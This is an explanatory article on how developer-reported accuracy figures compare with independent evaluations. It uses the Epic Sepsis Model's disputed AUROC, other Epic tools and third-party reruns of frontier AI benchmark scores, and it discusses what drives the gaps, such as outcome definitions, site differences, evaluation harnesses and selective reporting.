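# What the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy claims teach about AI developers' evaluations of their own systems

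## What did Epic claim for its sepsis model, and what did outsiders find?

The Epic Sepsis Model (ESM) is a program that repeatedly estimates, during a hospital stay, how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic Systems supplies the model along with its electronic health record, the software hospital staff use to order tests and record care. Epic told customers that the model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measures how well a model separates patients who get sepsis from those who don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test on their own patients that found an area under the curve of 0.63.

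Epic's figure is a developer-reported evaluation, meaning a test result that a company produced and published about its own system. (In health care people also say "vendor-reported".) The Michigan test was an independent evaluation, meaning that the people who designed, ran and reported it did not work for Epic and Epic could not overrule them. Companies that build the most capable AI models also test their own products and publish the results, and much of what the public knows about those models comes from such reports. The sepsis model is far simpler, but it is a rare case where a developer's figure and an outsider's figure are both available for the same product, along with a fairly clear account of why they differ.

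### Sepsis and the case for early warning

Sepsis is a faulty response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Any kind of infection can cause it, including viral infections such as COVID-19, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) guidance *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements*. CDC's *About Sepsis* reports that at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care. One in three adults who die in a hospital had sepsis during the stay, though sepsis did not necessarily cause all of those deaths.

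Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and they want to start early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, write only that some data favour early, aggressive treatment.

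It is hard to know whom to treat for sepsis. Fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count are common in sepsis, but other conditions cause them too, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Bennett and colleagues note that medicine has no validated "criterion standard" for sepsis, meaning no laboratory or other test whose result everyone accepts as final. Karandeep Singh, the Michigan study's senior author, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis after the fact but often cannot tell while it is unfolding. Hospitals also have an administrative reason to care about sepsis, since federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

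Sepsis has no definitive test, which makes a warning model hard to evaluate. Before counting hits and misses, the evaluator has to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic and the Michigan team decided differently, and most of the argument about the ESM stems from that difference.

### How the model works

Version 1 of the ESM, the version that the Michigan team tested, is a penalised logistic regression, a standard statistical method and an old one. It takes facts from the patient's record, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

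p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the facts and the b's are the weights. "Penalised" means that the developer accepts a worse match to past cases in order to keep the weights small, which makes the model less likely to pick up chance patterns in the data. According to Bennett and colleagues, the facts cover demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Staff see the result as a score from 0 to 100.

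Epic developed the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation). Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Epic did not name the three systems and that Michigan Medicine was not among them. They describe a model that produces a new score every 20 minutes, but not all hospitals ran it at that interval. Scores came every 15 minutes in the 2021 test and about every two hours in the five Colorado hospitals that Bennett and colleagues studied.

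The software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches a threshold, which each hospital has to choose. According to Kamran and colleagues, Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine's hospital operations committee chose 6.

By 2021, Epic counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic released a second version in November 2022, but Dutta and colleagues cite Epic's count that 125 health care organisations were still running version 1 in May 2025, compared with 78 running version 2.

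### The Michigan test

The Michigan team carried out an external validation, which tests a prediction model on patients from places or times not used to build it. They described their study as the first independent validation of the ESM. Singh came to the study after the health system asked him to chair a committee on its uses of machine learning and he grew curious about vendors who disclosed little about how well their tools performed, according to a *Wired* report recounted by Healthcare Innovation.

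The team, with Andrew Wong as first author, went back through the records of 27,697 adults who stayed at Michigan Medicine between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. Those patients had 38,455 hospitalisations, and by the team's definition sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At the threshold of 6 the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations. It missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. Subtraction gives everything else:

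| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Three of the usual measures of an alarm can be calculated from this table. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, is 33% (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 83% (29,775 of 35,903). Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are true cases, is 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff who answered the alerts would examine about eight patients for each case of sepsis they found.

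The model had a specificity of 83%, meaning it wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Because those patients outnumbered patients with sepsis by 14 to 1, this error rate produced thousands of false alarms, far more than the 843 correct alerts. Flagged stays were still somewhat more likely to involve sepsis, at 12% compared with 7% of all stays. The absence of an alert was less informative, since 95% of stays without one were free of sepsis, compared with 93% of all stays.

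All of these figures depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms, but also the number of cases caught. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in many papers). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half.

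The Michigan data contain about 92 million pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis in 63% of them, which is an AUC of 0.63. The 95% confidence interval was 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error cannot explain the gap from Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1, so Epic's range is between half and two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect, and the Michigan figure is about a quarter of the way.

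Some press coverage misread the AUROC. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* described it as the share of at-risk patients whom the model identifies, and MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) described it as the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly. Both descriptions are wrong. At Michigan's threshold, the model identified 33% of sepsis cases and classified 80% of stays correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly. Because an AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends also reporting sensitivity and PPV at thresholds that a hospital would really use.

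### What the alerts added to ordinary care

An alert does little good if doctors are already treating the patient for sepsis, so the Michigan team also measured how often the model flagged patients whose sepsis the staff seemed to have missed. The team assumed that staff had recognized the sepsis if they gave antibiotics before it began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in that time.

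The team reported that those 183 made up 7% of all 2,552 cases. News stories, and at one point the team itself, described this as 7% of the cases that clinicians missed, which understates how well the model did. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model failed to flag got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. Adding the 183 gives around 870 patients with sepsis who went without timely antibiotics, and the model flagged about one in five of them.

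The model flagged about one in five of the patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. That is better than the 7% obtained by counting the same patients as a share of everyone with sepsis, but it is still low for a warning system. About two-thirds of all patients with sepsis received timely antibiotics, while the model flagged one-third. By this measure, the doctors and nurses at Michigan Medicine were about twice as good at spotting sepsis as the model.

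The alerts also take up staff attention. The 183 patients came from 6,971 stays with alerts, or one in 38. Singh estimated that staff would need eight examinations to find each case of sepsis, even if they looked only at a patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation puts the number at 15 if each patient can trigger only one alert, and at 109 if staff re-examine patients at every high score to look for sepsis within the next four hours. The eight and the 15 are hard to reconcile, since both supposedly describe first alerts, but the published counts yield eight.

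After enough false alarms, people stop paying attention even to the useful ones, which hospital workers call alert fatigue. Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician who wrote a commentary on the study, described to MedCity News a patient with a fast-moving lung disease who was short of breath and had a rapid heart rate. The software flagged the man as possibly septic two or three times a day, and each time the nurses wondered whether they were failing him.

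### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in statements to several news outlets, objecting mainly to the threshold the researchers used. The company told Jercich that they had picked a low value in a "hypothetical configuration", which would suit a rapid response team trying to catch as many possible cases as it could. Epic said attending physicians and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false positives. It added that the study did not account for the analysis and tuning a hospital must do before using the model.

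This point has some merit, because every alarm trades missed cases against false alarms, and the 12% PPV applies to only one threshold. But that threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and a hospital committee had chosen it. Raising it from 6 to 8, for example, would also have made the model miss more cases, when it already caught only 33% of them. Most importantly, the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would have been 0.63 whatever score Michigan had chosen.

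Tuning is harder to assess, because the published statements don't specify what it includes beyond choosing a threshold. Version 1 had fixed weights, as Dutta and colleagues note, so hospitals could not retrain it on their own patients. A mistake in connecting a hospital's records to the model's inputs could in principle lower the AUROC, but Epic did not allege such a mistake at Michigan in any of its published remarks.

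Epic also used the study's own count to defend the model. A spokesperson told TechTarget that, used in real time, the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a fair reading of the count, provided staff act on alerts when one in 38 correctly identifies a missed patient. The spokesperson also said the model had been shown to identify patients up to four hours before clinicians do, which gives the maximum lead rather than the typical one. In the Colorado hospitals, the model's score typically did not cross a threshold of 5 until seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, point out that the model was not running in the emergency departments there, which may explain part of the delay.

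The Michigan researchers had complained that Epic kept documents about the model's performance confidential and that no peer reviewer had seen them. Epic answered, in a statement printed by Fierce Healthcare, that administrators could see the full formula and the inputs on their own systems, and that customers could find accuracy measurements on a company website. Both accounts can be true, because the measurements were available to hospitals that had bought the model but not to researchers or patients outside Epic's customer base.

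Epic also cited a Colorado preprint in which the model beat the hospitals' existing early warning score. In September 2021, it publicised a new independent study that linked the system to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes (Epic, 2021). Whether a warning system helps patients is arguably the more important question, but answering it would not explain why one AUROC was 0.63 and the other at least 0.76.

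### Who counts as having had sepsis

The Michigan researchers offered a better explanation. When Epic developed the model, it counted a patient as a sepsis case if the hospital billed for sepsis, and it set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Hospitals and departments bill differently, Singh said, and billing codes alone are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Wong told MedCity News that the model learned "which patients will be billed for sepsis", whether or not they met the clinical criteria.

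The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the CDC and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria. It also counted if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis and the patient also showed, within six hours, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of a failing organ.

The two definitions can differ when nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, so no doctor intervenes and no code for sepsis reaches the bill. Epic's definition counts this patient as never having had sepsis, so a low score from the model is treated as correct. Under the Michigan definition, the same score is a miss if the measurements in the record meet the criteria. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic had built a model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", but hospitals buy a warning system for the patients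 whose sepsis clinicians miss.

Michigan's definition of sepsis is also imperfect. It uses the CDC's criteria, which, as Dutta and colleagues describe them, include blood cultures and antibiotics, so it too depends partly on what doctors chose to do. No test can definitively diagnose sepsis, so every definition is a compromise, and which one is suitable depends on the purpose.

The definition of sepsis can change the model's score substantially. Dutta's team ran version 2 of the model on 198,494 hospital encounters and scored the same predictions against three accepted definitions, which gave AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That nine-point spread is large beside the 13 to 20 points between Michigan's figure and Epic's, but it comes from a different version of the model, so we can't infer from it how much of the 2021 gap was due to the definition. The Colorado study is more comparable because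 it tested version 1. It defined sepsis by diagnosis codes alone and found an AUROC of 0.73, well above Michigan's figure and a little below Epic's range. That is about what one would expect if the definition explained much of the gap but not all of it.

The results may differ because the patients differed. In an editorial published alongside the study, physicians from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente argued that a model can succeed in one setting or period and fail in another, Fierce Healthcare reports. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of version 1 have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure matches what Kamran and colleagues found when they counted only scores from before any sign of treatment.

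University of Michigan reports Singh's view that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides differ over the onset and timing of sepsis. On Twitter he asked people not to gloat about Epic. Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) reports him saying that his group had also tested another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, and found it just as effective as Epic claimed. Nothing in the public record of the dispute suggests that Epic invented or miscalculated its figures of 0.76 to 0.83.

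A developer's figure can be correct and still mislead the people who rely on it. Epic had measured how well its model anticipated the sepsis that clinicians treated and hospitals billed. A hospital reading "sepsis" and "0.83" on an information sheet would naturally assume the figure measured how well the model predicted sepsis that its staff had yet to notice. Epic alone chose which measurement to report. Singh told Contagion that the developer entirely determines what such a sheet reports.

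### What frontier developers publish

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also publish information sheets. When companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI release a new model, they publish a system card, which reports their tests of the model and can run to hundreds of pages. It includes scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as programming, mathematics or science. It also covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Other tests examine the model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives its users, goes along with harmful requests or tries to get around its developers' limits.

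Businesses use these results to choose a model, and governments and safety researchers use them to judge what it might do in the wrong hands. They often have little other evidence. The system card usually appears on the day of release, before most outsiders have used the model. Anyone can later rerun a public benchmark, but developers keep some of the most dangerous test questions private, and they may run those tests on a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which they never release to the public. Michigan Medicine had a licence for Epic's model and 38,455 of its own hospitalisations to test it on, but few readers of a system card have anything comparable.

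## Do developers' own numbers usually turn out too high?

The Epic Sepsis Model became well known because outsiders measured much lower accuracy than Epic had reported, so we can't use it to judge how large such gaps usually are. That requires comparing developers' figures with outsiders' figures for many products. Both figures exist for a fair number of health care products, including much of Epic's own catalogue, and the outsiders' figure is usually lower, though sometimes only slightly. Developers' figures for frontier models have held up better in the few comparisons available, but those comparisons are easier to pass.

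### Epic's other prediction tools

Epic supplies hospitals with several prediction models besides the sepsis score. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for outside tests of these models from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. When at least two studies tested the same prediction model, they combined the results with a random-effects model, a kind of average that assumes the true figure differs from place to place, which keeps one huge study from outweighing the small ones.

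| Model | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outsiders' AUROC | Outside studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis (version 1) | Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| No-show | Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death in the coming year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration Index | Transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
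| ICU mortality | Death of intensive care patients | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

The outside figure is lower than Epic's in all six rows. If outside figures were equally likely to fall above or below Epic's, all six would be lower only once in 64 times. But the gap is only one point (0.01) for deterioration and ICU mortality and three for readmission, compared with 11 or more for each of the other three models.

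Epic's figures can fail to hold up even when the outcome is a plain fact rather than a disputed diagnosis such as sepsis. For its no-show model, which predicts whether patients will miss appointments, outsiders measured 0.62 against Epic's 0.77.

Some of the gaps shrink when we account for which patients the outsiders studied. The end-of-life pool combines 215,731 adults aged 65 or older, for whom the AUROC was 0.82, with two much smaller groups of cancer patients, for whom it was 0.73 and 0.71. Ranking patients by their risk of death is harder when all of them are gravely ill. Compared with the AUROC for the large general group alone, Epic's figure is 0.07 too high, about half the pooled gap.

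The readmission gap may disappear. Its pool includes a Swiss hospital, a group of cancer patients, and 467 people receiving antibiotics as outpatients, for whom the model scored 0.51, close to guessing. The other four results, from general inpatients at American hospitals, are 0.71, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76, which average 0.73, the same as Epic's figure. Patel and colleagues list readmission among three models that fell short of Epic's reported range, but the shortfall seems to come from unusual patients, and the two confidence intervals also meet at 0.73.

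Epic's numbers were about right for three of its models and clearly too high for three others. The published studies could understate the problem because, as Patel and colleagues point out, researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. They could also plausibly overstate it, because a widely used product that fails makes a more interesting paper than one that works as described. The pooled sepsis data come from only Michigan Medicine and one other hospital network, and they don't include the Colorado hospitals where version 1 scored 0.73.

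### One model at nine hospitals

That other network supplied most of the sepsis data. In a 2023 research letter, Lyons and colleagues reported on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. They later gave Patel's team the AUROC for each hospital: 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72.

The same researchers tested the same model at all nine hospitals, so differences in who ran the test can't explain the 18-point range. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Sepsis was present in 12% of encounters at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs and in less than 5% at the two with the highest. A higher rate of sepsis doesn't by itself lower an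 AUROC, but the researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from sicker patients' other illnesses.

This limits what a hospital can learn from any single figure. The lowest-scoring hospital contributed 233,875 encounters, which gave a very precise 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.55, but that result is almost no help in predicting how the model will perform at another hospital. The nine figures have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a tenth hospital could plausibly see anything from about 0.5 to 0.8. Results for Epic's other tools vary similarly. For each of the five models with several studies, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences between sites rather than to chance.

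Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 came from three sites and Michigan's 0.63 came from one, so differences between hospitals could explain some of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, since none of the nine hospitals reached even 0.76. Part of the rest is likely because Epic used billing and clinicians' actions to decide who had sepsis.

### Does it matter who runs the test?

A model can score lower when outsiders test it, even if its developer was scrupulous. Developers fit a model to past patients, and some of the patterns it picks up are accidents of those patients that won't recur, a problem known as overfitting. Developers may also try many versions and keep the one with the best score, which is likely to be partly luck. The patients also change between the developer's test and the outside one. To find out whether developers also favor their own products, we would need to hold all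 this constant and change only the tester, and few studies come close to doing that.

Developers themselves often report lower performance when they test a model on new patients. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* reviewed 101 models for stomach cancer, of which 81 had no external validation. The other 20 had 32 validations between them, 22 of which were published in the same paper as the model. Performance fell by a median of about three points from development to validation, with changes ranging from a four-point gain to a 29-point loss. A drop of a few points is therefore normal and is little evidence of a developer's honesty or dishonesty.

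Most models never get an outside test. Siontis and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, followed 127 new risk models and found external validations for only 32. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* counted 380 new AI models for predicting heart disease and no independent validations. The developers had tested 103 of these on outside data themselves, and none had an AUROC below 0.7. Developers seem to choose models that already look good for outside testing, so published results look better than they would if every model were tested.

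The most direct evidence that results depend on who runs the test comes from criminal justice and psychiatry. Prisons and psychiatric hospitals use questionnaires and checklists to judge how likely a person is to be violent, and the people who design these tools often study how well they work. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, gathered studies of nine such tools, covering 30,165 people. (This is Jay Singh, not the Karandeep Singh of the Michigan sepsis study.) The three researchers measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A tool that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1.

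The average ratio was 6.22 in studies co-written by a tool's designer, compared with 3.08 in independent studies. Under a standard conversion that assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, these ratios correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.67. This nine-point gap is about as large as many of the gaps between Epic's figures and those of outside testers.

Earlier reviews disagreed about whether designers report better results for their own tools. Blair and colleagues found that they do. Another review found no such effect, but its authors had helped to design two of the tools. A master's thesis also found no effect, but designers of well-known tools had supervised it. Singh and colleagues found that 25 of the studies in their review had a tool's designer or translator as an author, and that none of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

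The nine-point gap is still shaky. It rests on 12 groups of people studied by designers, compared with 92 studied by others, and the two sets used different tools. More than a fifth of the independent groups involved a psychopathy checklist whose makers hadn't intended it to predict violence, while none of the designers' groups did. Statistical adjustment is of limited use with only 12 groups. The result also depends on counting people rated as moderate risk as high risk, as in the main analysis. When Singh and colleagues counted them as low risk instead, they found no clear effect.

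Even if the gap is real, something other than bias could explain it. People fill in these checklists, and the designers may be better at it or train their staff more carefully. In that case their figure would be accurate for expert users but too high for everyone else. The same ambiguity arises with frontier models.

Outside testers sometimes get higher figures than developers do. ColonFlag is a model that uses routine blood tests to flag people who may have bowel cancer. Its developers tested it on British patients three to six months before diagnosis and published a figure of 0.81, while another team, also using British patients, got 0.844, according to *Clinical Prediction Models Incorporating Blood Test Trend for Cancer Detection*. The developers' data lacked one of the blood measurements that the model needs, which put them at a disadvantage.

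Michigan's researchers also tested Epic's Deterioration Index and found AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83, in line with Epic's own figure of 0.80. This is a useful check on Michigan's sepsis result. If the researchers were hostile to Epic, or if Michigan's patients were unusually hard to predict, the Deterioration Index should have scored lower there too.

### Frontier scores that outsiders have rerun

Disputes over AI scores also tend to become famous because something went wrong, as with OpenAI's o3 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and Meta's Llama 4 on the public voting site LMArena. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, made a more systematic comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It compared developers' reported scores with its own for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each the best it had tested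 from a different developer.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
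| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The GPQA scores reported for eight developers' models were on average 0.7 percentage points higher than the scores Epoch measured, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Without Mistral, the average difference rises to 1.1 points, and six of the seven remaining developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured.

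Epoch's test could have caught only a large exaggeration. The standard error measures how far a score might be off by chance, and a difference has to be about twice the standard error to count as significant. The standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the difference had to be around 4 points for Grok 4, 6 for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, and about 5 for a typical model. A developer could have added 3 points to any of these models' true scores without failing the test.

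Across the seven developers, the average difference is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1 if their errors are independent, so the true average probably lies between −1 and +3. This range is approximate because Epoch AI's standard errors seem to reflect mostly the choice of test questions, which shouldn't matter when both sides use the same ones. They also leave out any luck in the developer's own runs. Epoch AI averages 16 runs for most models on GPQA Diamond, but a developer that ran the test once could easily have been a couple of points out in either direction. When Epoch AI ran one open model under several settings, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant with so few questions.

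*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) covered many more benchmarks and found a bigger gap. The project, part of a research fellowship called SPAR, matched developers' scores with third-party scores for the same model on the same benchmark, producing 194 pairs across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap didn't differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

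There are reasons to treat the average gap of 5.0 points with caution. Language models did much of the matching of scores, and mismatched versions of a model could create a gap where none exists. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists 27 problems with the method, including a tendency to select reasoning variants of models. The same page presents a difference of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. The independent scores also come largely from organisations that test every model in a standard way, which may not show each model's best performance, so some of the gap could come from third parties scoring too low.

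A reproduction of OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-20b shows how that happens. OpenAI released this fairly small model in August 2025 for anyone to download and run. It reported that the model solved 60.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. To attempt them, a model has to open files, edit code and run programs, so it needs a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits that testers run it with. OpenAI didn't publish its harness or say exactly which tools it had provided. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that nobody outside the company had matched the scores.

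Mavrin worked out the missing tools from the model's behaviour. Logs from an earlier public test of a larger version, gpt-oss-120b, showed that it had tried 860 times to use an editing tool the testers hadn't given it, which suggested it had learned to use the tool in training. Mavrin then ran the smaller model without defining any tools, recorded which ones it tried to call and with what inputs, and built working copies. The new harness also exchanged messages in the format OpenAI had used in training, whereas other software converted them into a more common one.

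With these changes, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting and 53.3% at its medium setting. OpenAI had reported 60.7% and 53.2%. On a mathematics competition, the model scored 91.7%, compared with OpenAI's 90.4%. Mavrin restarted attempts at the highest setting when the model ran out of space for its reasoning, which may have helped a little. Even so, the results are about as close as one could expect with margins of error of roughly four points.

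OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, a score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's public leaderboard has it at 26%. Mavrin didn't rerun the larger model, but the missing tool is a good explanation for much of the gap. A less careful outsider would have concluded from the two scores alone that OpenAI had more than doubled the true figure. A developer whose AI agent scores badly in someone else's harness has a much stronger complaint than Epic had about Michigan's alert threshold, which couldn't have affected the AUROC.

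In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud computing division built a harness, ran 38 models through sets of programming and computer tasks five times each, and compared the results with 66 published scores. The published score fell within their margin of error in 44 cases. Their own result was significantly higher than the published one in 17 cases and significantly lower in five. By this count, developers understated their models' performance more than three times as often as they overstated it.

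The comparison favours the developers. Gupta and colleagues adapted the harness to each family of models to bring out the models' full ability, for example by telling Anthropic's Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls. Some of the published scores for one benchmark came from its own leaderboard rather than from the developer. The study shows that skilled engineers can usually reach the published figures, but a customer with ordinary software may still get less, much as a prison might get less from a violence checklist than its designer does. Four of the five shortfalls were on one benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose public version accidentally let models look up later changes to the code.

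Other researchers have been unable to reproduce some scores. OpenSWE, a research project, reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified for a model it had trained. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports 44.0% for that model on a sample of 100 of the tasks, even though the OpenSWE team had sent settings for its harness. The margin of error from chance is about ten points for a sample that size, so the choice of sample probably doesn't explain the 18-point gap unless those 100 tasks were harder than the rest. The harnesses may well still have differed, since OpenSWE hadn't released all of its own.

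On average, public benchmark scores show no gap close to the size of the sepsis model's. The results are consistent with developers exaggerating by anywhere from zero to about 5 points, and a poor evaluation harness can easily lower a model's score by more than that.

### Scores that nobody has rerun

The comparisons above cover a tiny share of published results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there is rarely a second score to compare it with. That party is often an independent leaderboard, so the share of pairs with scores only from developers is lower than 98.2%.

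Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such groups and flagged 94 of them, or 51.9%, for differences above a 5% threshold. They also give a much lower rate of 7.2% across all combinations with more than one reporting party. We can't infer from either rate how often developers exaggerate, because the rates don't show whose score was higher and the threshold doesn't account for chance. Two honest tests of the same model on GPQA Diamond could differ by 5 points.

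Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ, because the reports leave out the settings. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat a test, such as the limit on the length of a model's answer, while the developers supplied none. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out tasks with tools and the harness matters most.

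Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used AI models to code a random sample of 40 technical reports for downloadable models. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Developers copied rival models' scores from elsewhere in 22 reports and reran the rivals under the same conditions in only eight. Copying can make a comparison unfair even if every number is correct, because the developer may have tuned the set-up for its own model but taken the rival's score from a test that wasn't tuned for the rival.

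If a developer reports its public benchmark scores accurately, that is some evidence that its other numbers are accurate too. The same staff may well run the company's public and private tests, with much of the same software, and a team that reports its GPQA Diamond score correctly is probably competent. But the developer also knows that outsiders will rerun GPQA Diamond soon after a release, so exaggerating that score would be foolish. It is much less likely to be caught exaggerating results from a test with secret questions, or from a version of the model that never leaves the company.

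One accurate figure from a developer doesn't show that its other figures are accurate. Epic's figure for the Deterioration Index was within a point of the average from outside evaluations, but its figures for sepsis and missed appointments were more than ten points too high. A hospital that checked the Deterioration Index and then trusted Epic's other figures would have overestimated how accurate those two models were.

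Developers also choose which results to publicise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, describe a shift from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts that highlight selected benchmarks. Such a post can report every score accurately and still make the model look better than it is. The website Live in the Future gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model seemed about two months behind the best American ones. On a set that a US government centre had fixed in advance, including some tests that weren't public, the lag was eight months. The US government isn't neutral in this comparison, and different benchmarks measure different abilities. But both estimates could rest on correct scores, and rerunning DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks wouldn't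 reveal the difference.

Rerunning a benchmark is also a much weaker check than the one the sepsis model failed. The Michigan researchers used new patients and their own definition of sepsis, while Epoch gave the models the same 198 questions the developers had used and marked the responses against the same answers. If an outsider had similarly rerun Epic's model on Epic's own development patients, with Epic's definition of sepsis, the result might well have confirmed the range of 0.76 to 0.83.

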